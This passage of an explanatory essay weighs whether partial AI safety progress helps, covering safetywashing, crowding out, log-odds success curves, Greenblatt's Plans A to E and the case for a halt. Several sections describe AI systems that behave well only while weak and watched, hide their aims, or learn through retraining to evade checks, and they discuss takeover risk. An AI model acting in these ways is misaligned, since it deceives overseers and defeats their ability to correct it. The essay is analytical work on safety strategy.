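Some safety work reassures people without reducing risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that "safetywashing", or making work look as if it improves safety when it doesn't, can undermine genuine efforts. It notes that a more capable model may score better on some safety measures while becoming more dangerous overall. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that sincere people can also create false reassurance. Based on three past technological disasters, it concludes that an organisation can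 complete every test and review and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those same procedures. For example, if reviewers accept one slightly worrying result and nothing bad follows, they may accept a worse one next time.

A developer that only appears to adopt a measure hasn't adopted it, so empty gestures don't show that partial adoption is harmful. But they can make a count of adopters overstate progress. Guest and colleagues recommend that outside experts assess safety claims in public, praising good work as well as criticising bad work.

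### When only cautious developers use the research

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* claims that even excellent research can raise the risk that AI kills everyone. The post has four premises. Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster. Cautious laboratories progress more slowly than reckless ones. Reckless laboratories are more likely to kill everyone. And without a strong push for regulation, cautious laboratories will adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones will.

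These premises imply that new safety methods slow cautious laboratories and let reckless ones pull ahead. Investors then move their money to the leaders, whose better AI helps them build the next generation sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could raise the total risk. Suppose a cautious laboratory with a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one with a 30% risk are equally likely to win a race, and only the winner's risk matters. The total risk is then 17.5%. If a new method cuts the cautious laboratory's risk to 1% but slows the laboratory so much that it wins only a quarter of the time, the total risk rises to about 23%.

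But the reckless laboratory may also adopt some of the research. If it adopted a cheap version that cut its own risk from 30% to 20%, the total would fall to about 15%, lower than before the research. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that reckless laboratories will reject even convincing safety methods. The author says it matters a great deal how far this is true.

The record so far supports the claim for measures that burden developers heavily and contradicts it for less burdensome ones, which have spread much more widely. These also hardly slow anyone down, so they do little harm this way. The worrying methods are those that cautious developers are only just willing to adopt and others aren't.

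The author says the weakest premise may be that caution slows a laboratory down. Cautious laboratories might attract investors and business customers, or avoid failures that would set them back. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the strongest safeguards and also some of the most capable models. They hadn't visibly lost the lead because of their precautions, although they might have been further ahead without them.

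A pessimist can't easily combine this argument with the claim that one careless developer is enough, because this argument assumes that only the winner matters. If both laboratories eventually build dangerous systems and fail independently, the new method lowers the total risk from 33.5% to 30.7%, however slow the cautious laboratory becomes (unless leading makes the reckless one more dangerous). And if only the winner matters, making the likely winner safer is very valuable.

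### Work that companies would have done anyway

Safety research may also achieve little because it replaces other safety research. A company that cares only about profit will spend money on safety until another dollar spent there earns it no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose this comes to $100 million a year, and a charity then pays for $10 million of the same work. The company can cut its own safety spending to $90 million and put the other $10 million into capabilities. The total amount of safety research is then the same as before, and AI progress is slightly faster. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out, to distinguish it from a developer's decision to build something more dangerous.

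The argument is strongest for work with obvious commercial value, such as stopping a coding agent from cheating on its tests, and much weaker for work that companies wouldn't fund. *when is ai safety research harmful* gives highly theoretical research as an example of work companies wouldn't fund, and ways of checking that countries are keeping to a treaty would be another.

Warning signs may produce a similar balance. An incident such as the July 2026 break-in frightens companies and governments into taking more care, which leads to fewer incidents, and then people relax. Research that prevents small incidents might therefore prevent the scare that would have led to stronger rules. But this balance can last only while AI systems are too weak to take over. Once they are strong enough, the first clear warning could be the catastrophe itself, so people would need working safeguards before they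 knew the systems had become that strong.

Companies also don't adjust as neatly as this argument requires. An outside group that finds a method a year before a company would have could make a great difference if a dangerous model appears during that year. A careless developer can use a published method that it would never have paid to invent. Researchers who care about catastrophes may look for hidden faults, while a company under commercial pressure would settle for removing the visible ones.

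### What would show net harm

With so many possible side effects, some researchers say they can't tell whether most safety work helps or harms, and suspect that it roughly cancels out. Defenders of the work reply that uncertainty about side effects doesn't make the expected benefit zero. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a 30% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of raising the risk by two points. The project could backfire, but on average it lowers the risk by 0.4 points.

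This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the average is favourable. If the bad outcome raised the risk by eight points instead of two, the same project would do harm on average. So the question has to be settled separately for each measure.

To show net harm, a critic would need evidence that a measure changed what people did, such as how many systems a developer released, how much it spent on safety or whether a law passed. The change would also have to be large enough to outweigh the direct benefit, as with the 2.6-fold increase in deployments in the earlier example. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers report how their work affects both safety and general capabilities, to show that it reduces total risk. Such reports would help expose the relative progress problem, but they wouldn't show what a developer would have released without the research.

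A good test case is the extra protection against biological weapons that several developers added to new models in 2025. If the companies would have released the models anyway, the safeguards reduced the danger. But if the companies would otherwise have kept the models back, the safeguards made it possible to release them, which created a danger that nobody would have faced without the safeguards.

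Suppose the safeguards prevented 90% of the danger. Then they increased the expected risk only if the companies were less than 10% likely to have released the models without them. Nobody outside the companies knows that chance, but several developers have since released powerful models with easily broken protections, so the chance was probably well above 10% for at least some companies.

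## What a step towards safety is worth when the outcome is all or nothing

When the outcome is all or nothing, the value of a step towards safety depends on whether we know how much safety is needed. If humanity needed a known amount to survive, half that amount would seem as useless as half a bridge, even if the measures behind it had no harmful side effects. But nobody knows how much safety AI requires.

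### When nobody knows how much is enough

Suppose we could count safety in units, and humanity survives only if the total reaches some required number. Nobody knows the number, but it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. With 3 units, the chance of survival is 30%, because there is a 30% chance that the required number is 3 or less. A fourth unit raises the chance of survival to 40%, even though the outcome is still all or nothing.

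If everyone knows that the requirement is 9, going from 3 to 4 adds nothing by itself. In general, a step is worth the probability that the requirement lies between the old level and the new one. A pessimist can therefore think the requirement is probably high and still value an early step. Someone who sees an 80% chance that the requirement is between 8 and 10, and spreads the other 20% evenly from 0 to 10, should expect going from 3 to 4 to raise the chance of success by two percentage points.

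A step can matter even when the requirement is known, because nobody knows how much other people will contribute. Suppose the requirement is 9 units and other people will supply a whole number of units from 0 to 9, each equally likely. One more unit turns failure into success if the others supply exactly 8. That has a one in ten chance of happening, so the extra unit again raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. It is worthless only to someone who knows both the requirement and that the others won't end up one unit short of it.

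The same reasoning applies to the number of developers that must adopt a measure. The argument that partial adoption is worth nothing assumes that all five must adopt it. Fewer might be enough if careful developers can defend the world against careless ones, as Davidson thought possible. If the number needed were equally likely to be anything from one to five, each adopter would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival. If there were an 80% chance that all five were needed, and a 5% chance for each smaller number, each of the first four adopters would add five points and the fifth would add 80.

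The first adoption has value even if it is certain that all five developers must adopt. If each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of adopting, the first developer's decision raises the chance of survival from zero to 6.25%. If three of the others have already adopted, the same decision raises it from zero to 50%. The decision is worth nothing only if at least one of the others is certain to refuse.

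### The success curve

If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere, every unit of progress is equally valuable. But people may think it probably lies in some middle range. The chance of survival then follows an S-shaped success curve, which relates how well people handle a problem to the probability of a good outcome. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

People usually draw it as a logistic curve, which is based on odds. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The log odds, L, are the natural logarithm of that number. To turn them back into a probability, use

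Chance of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Adding one unit to the log odds of survival always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, but the increase in the chance of survival depends on the starting chance.

| Log odds, before and after | Chance of survival, before and after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −7 to −6 | 0.09% to 0.25% | 0.16 |
| −5 to −4 | 0.7% to 1.8% | 1.1 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% to 11.9% | 7.2 |
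| −0.5 to 0.5 | 37.8% to 62.2% | 24 |
| 2 to 3 | 88.1% to 95.3% | 7.2 |

A unit of progress adds about 150 times less to the chance of success when that chance is near 0.1% than when it is near 50%. This is a more careful version of the claim that partial success is worth nothing, and it may well be true of a world with a one in a thousand chance. But seven such units would raise that world's chance from 0.09% to 50%, and nobody can reach the large gains without first making the small ones.

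Nobody has measured this curve for AI. The logistic shape is a convenient assumption, and there is no way to tell how many years of research it takes to raise the log odds by one unit, or whether a unit requires as much research at the bottom of the curve as in the middle.

### Dying with dignity

Yudkowsky thinks humanity's chance of survival is close to zero. On April Fools' Day in 2022, he proposed that since survival looked unattainable, people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". The post's title was partly a joke, but he meant his estimate of the odds seriously. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance, however tiny, earns one "bit" of dignity, which is about 0.69 of the units in the table.

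On this measure, small steps count. Yudkowsky gives credit for research that lets somebody warn a company's managers about a dangerous system, even if the managers go ahead anyway. He also gives credit for DeepMind and Anthropic backing off, although he expected Facebook's laboratory to destroy the world about a year later. He was praising this kind of partial success two months before he published *AGI Ruin*, which treats it as nearly useless for survival.

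The two positions are consistent, because measuring progress in log odds changes how it feels without changing how likely survival is. Few people can stay motivated by adding a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival. For anyone who knows humanity's current chance, the project that adds the most log odds also adds the most probability.

It made some readers feel worse. The forum post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* questions the mindset even if Yudkowsky is right about the odds and the aim of raising them. Its author finds talk of dying demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player, and playing to your outs means choosing the moves that would win if that card turned up.

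This advice could encourage a mistake that Yudkowsky warns against, where someone assumes their clever scheme will work on the grounds that everyone dies otherwise. He says people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If they make three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of existing. He thinks the worlds that survive are mostly ones where people faced their real situation, kept working and were ready for unexpected luck.

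An argument similar to the mistaken one is sound, though. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the log odds of success are −7 and a 10% chance that the odds are close to even. One unit of progress in both cases adds 0.9 × 0.16 plus 0.1 × 24 percentage points to the chance of success, or about 2.5 in total. Nearly all of this comes from the hopeful case, so the person doesn't need to assume that alignment is easy, only that it might not be hopeless.

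Log odds can mislead such a person. Suppose one project would add a unit only in the grim case and another only in the hopeful case. Weighting the units by the chance of each case makes the grim project look nine times better, yet the hopeful project adds about 17 times as much to the chance of survival. Averaging the probabilities first and then converting to log odds avoids this error. Yudkowsky's definition also avoids it, because it refers to humanity's overall odds.

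### Success without dignity

Karnofsky replied in 2023 that humanity isn't at the bottom of the curve, because it had a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover, by which he meant more than about 10%, even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He concluded that "every little bit" helps. At 10%, one more unit of log odds would raise the chance to 23%, a gain of 13 percentage points.

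He pictures a rather messy success. Developers first build AI at roughly the human level, and it turns out to be safe because alignment at that level is easier than people feared. A few ordinary precautions help, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous, or searching hard for situations in which a model misbehaves. Large numbers of aligned systems then help with alignment research and defence, much as in his race through a minefield. If one of these efforts goes very well, misaligned systems stay rare.

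Karnofsky compares safety measures to a bed net full of holes, which may still protect the person sleeping under it from malaria. He also says that successful human projects usually look like a disaster from close up, and gives the eradication of smallpox as an example of a threat people dealt with anyway.

He considers three objections to this picture, each of which he finds plausible but less than 50% likely. AI might jump far beyond its supervisors before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. Even human-level AI might tend to develop ambitious goals of its own. And attack might be much easier than defence, as Scher believes.

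That justifies less optimism than it seems to. If each of the three objections independently had a 45% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, the chance of escaping all three would be only 17%. This is still above his 10%, and the objections may not be fatal, so the figures are consistent with his estimate. But they show how someone can reject each argument for doom and still think doom is likely.

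The two views lead to different priorities. Karnofsky says that if the odds are close to zero, people tend to care only about buying time for a miracle and supporting exceptionally brilliant researchers. If humanity is on the steep part, good security, clear communication and a decent reputation with regulators matter too. He prefers the word "playbook" to "plan" because the measures he likes best help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even when people neglect the others.

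### Systems that are mostly aligned

A related doubt is whether partly aligning a single AI system is worth anything. MIRI discusses this in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. MIRI says alignment is not all-or-nothing, since it need not be perfect and people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But MIRI still expects a partly aligned AI to be catastrophic, because a mostly aligned AI doesn't lead to a mostly good outcome.

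MIRI's main reason is that an AI could behave well 95% of the time now for reasons that won't last. For instance, a system might be helpful because it is weak and people are watching, and stop once neither is true. Researchers can study weak systems for as long as they like, but the first system too powerful to stop will differ from them in many important ways, and researchers have to get that one right on the first try. MIRI thinks even a mature science would struggle to deal with all these differences in advance. It compares the present science of AI to alchemy, because developers train their systems without understanding what happens inside them.

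These reasons don't depend on fast progress. MIRI guesses that machine intelligence improves abruptly after crossing certain thresholds, but says its argument would hold without them. In the book's story, AI only somewhat more capable than humans causes a catastrophe.

How convincing this is depends on what "95% aligned" means. If it means the system behaves well on 95% of occasions, the other 5% could be scattered small mistakes that people can correct. But they could also be the occasions when the system has a chance to take over, in which case the good behaviour is worth almost nothing. If "95% aligned" means there is a 95% chance that the system is fully aligned, that chance is very valuable. MIRI's objection doesn't apply to this second meaning, because a method that makes full alignment more likely can greatly reduce risk even if every partly aligned system would be fatal.

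A 2025 Anthropic proposal relied on repeatedly finding and fixing failures. The company would check a model at several points in training with many methods at once, including some that examine its internal workings. If a check found signs of misalignment, the company would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage and try again. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, it would change plans and explain why alignment seemed out of reach.

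A simple calculation shows why MIRI and Anthropic could disagree about the same procedure. Suppose the checks catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and the company keeps training until a model passes.

| Chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

Passing the checks multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by ten in every row, which adds the same amount to the log odds. If alignment succeeds in half of all attempts, a model that passes is fairly safe. If it succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, a model that passes still has a 91% chance of being misaligned. A second set of checks would lower that chance to about 50% if it had different blind spots, but wouldn't lower it at all if it had the same ones.

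The 90% is also too high if retraining teaches models to hide their faults, as Karnofsky warned. Anthropic's plan to look for the cause before trying again is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if the company can tell a real cause from a superficial one. MIRI's answer is therefore strongest if alignment rarely succeeds and misaligned systems are good at deception. Neither is certain, so partly effective checks are worth having, though a company that treated a pass as proof of safety would be seriously mistaken.

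### Greenblatt's five plans

People still have to choose which steps to work on. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), the chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to address the danger. The scenarios range from a world that cooperates to one where hardly anybody tries, which he calls Plan E.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | What happens |
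|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Countries invest heavily in safety and AI advances slowly under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company is willing to use its lead | 2 to 9 months | The company works on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI, perhaps in a rough and ready way |
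| D | Very little support from institutions | No real lead | A small team inside the company uses limited computing power for safety research and prepares a handover that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost none | None | Hardly anyone works on safety, so the priority is to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. By his estimates, the steps from doing nothing to full cooperation together reduce the risk by 68 percentage points. Even Plan E leaves a one in four chance that AI doesn't take over, which is far from the bottom of the success curve.

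He recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, after weighing how likely each plan is against how much risk it leaves. This makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. Plan A would be much safer than either, but he doesn't expect it to happen. Plan D closely resembles the company with ten worried employees that his colleague Shlegeris described.

Suppose, using invented chances of success, that a group could work on an international agreement and have a 3% chance of moving the world from Plan E to Plan A. This would lower the risk by 3% of 68 points, or about two points. Or the group could work with a careless company and have a 20% chance of moving that company from Plan E to Plan D. If only that company mattered, this would lower the risk by the same amount if Plan D were about ten points safer than Plan E.

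Plan C depends on what people can do in a few months. The leads measured in 2026 fall within its range of two to nine months, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks this probably isn't long enough. He gives several reasons in an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer has to, so researchers can't simply fix each fault as it shows up. There may be several new kinds of AI between today's and superintelligence, and developers may need to stop and start again more than once. Safety also requires giving something up, often time, and he doubts that anyone could build an aligned superintelligence at top speed.

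Kokotajlo isn't sure that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. He thinks a few years might be enough with the help of a huge number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers. But getting the first trustworthy AI researchers is part of the problem.

If the time needed to finish is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero to ten years, a six-month lead gives a 5% chance of finishing. If there is instead a good chance that a few months of hard work on known methods would be enough, the same lead might raise the chance of finishing by 30 percentage points or more. Most of the disagreement about Plan C is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

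### The case for a universal halt

A rival proposal is to work on stopping the development of dangerous AI everywhere. In 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. The forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that compares four possible futures and what each would need to go well. They prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which the world builds the means to stop AI development and then uses them. According to the post, this future depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

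The choice became more concrete in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote with four others. It presents a detailed Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's data centres and make AI research public. The AI Futures Project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can delay it until the world is ready.

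Soares prefers Plan S, a complete shutdown that the scenario also considers. In comments quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future that he has seen, but doubts that it would work. He expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would press on regardless. But he thinks trying Plan A could produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

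Greenblatt sees a different advantage in Plan A. He says it would still help if countries carried it out badly or only in part, because inspections and openness about research would achieve a lot by themselves, and a poor version could grow into a better one. A halt depends more on being carried out well and in full, since one large project that continues can undo much of its benefit.

Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario but was giving his own opinion, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why a very long halt might fail. International agreements collapse, as when the US-Russian nuclear arms treaties ended after a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal after barely two years. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing AI chips, which leaves 1.5% for a secret project that might reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and training methods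 also keep improving, so a dangerous AI might eventually need only a university's computers. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to wars and pandemics that aligned AI might have helped prevent.

The longer the halt has to last, the more serious the risk of collapse. A halt with a 5% chance of breaking down each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. Cutting the yearly chance to 2% raises these figures to 82% and 36%. If people need fifty years to solve alignment, even a halt with the lower yearly risk will probably end too soon.

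A collapse could also leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo points out that computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much. In his plan, if the agreement broke down, countries would destroy the data centres built since it was made. A halt could go further and close the factories that make advanced chips. That would slow a new race, but fewer rivals could then keep up with a secret project that had a few old chips.

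### The probabilities that decide between them

The choice depends on how likely catastrophe is with and without a halt, and on how much each effort would change the chance of a halt or the risk without one. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance of a halt, and that a halt would still leave a 20% risk of catastrophe because it might collapse. A campaign could raise the chance of a halt to 6%. For the same money, safety research at AI companies could lower the risk without a halt from 50% to 49%, a small gain in the log odds of avoiding catastrophe.

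| Risk without a halt | Reduction in total risk from the campaign | Reduction in total risk from the research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 points | 0.95 points |
| 80% | 0.60 points | 0.61 points |
| 90% | 0.70 points | 0.35 points |
| 98% | 0.78 points | 0.08 points |

Someone who thinks the risk is around 50% should choose the research, and someone who thinks it's 98% should choose the campaign, even though they agree about what the money can do. The two options are about equal when the risk is 80%. Greenblatt's figures for Plans C and D range from 7% to 75%, which favours the research on these assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far higher, so it makes sense that they favour a halt.

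If the campaign were less effective and raised the chance of a halt by only 0.1 percentage points, the two options would be about equal even at a 98% risk. People know very little about how large this effect would be. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, but that doesn't tell a donor how much another million dollars of campaigning would add. They may also be too optimistic about governments, or too pessimistic if a frightening incident suddenly changes what politicians will accept.

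A halt would also be worth less if it left more risk. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, while Greenblatt's earlier 7% covers only AI takeover. If someone put the risk at 90% and expected a halt to lower it only to 80%, the campaign would add just 0.1 points, less than a third of what the research would add.

Many critics of *AI 2040* don't expect superintelligence soon, and for them either option may be a waste. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he can't tell which side is right and suggests that both agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or a severe man-made pandemic. If enough of them occur, both sides would take a slowdown much more seriously. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is positive about the idea but sceptical that anyone would honour such an agreement, because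 people have already passed several supposed red lines without much thought.

Research and campaigning can also help each other. If safety staff at a careless company caught a model hiding its aims, they could make that company's next model safer and give governments a reason to negotiate. That would make the campaign in the example more likely to succeed, so part of the campaign's value would come from the research. Campaigning can help research too, because Plan E's remedy is political will and a company that expects regulation has more reason to give its safety staff the computing power they ask for.
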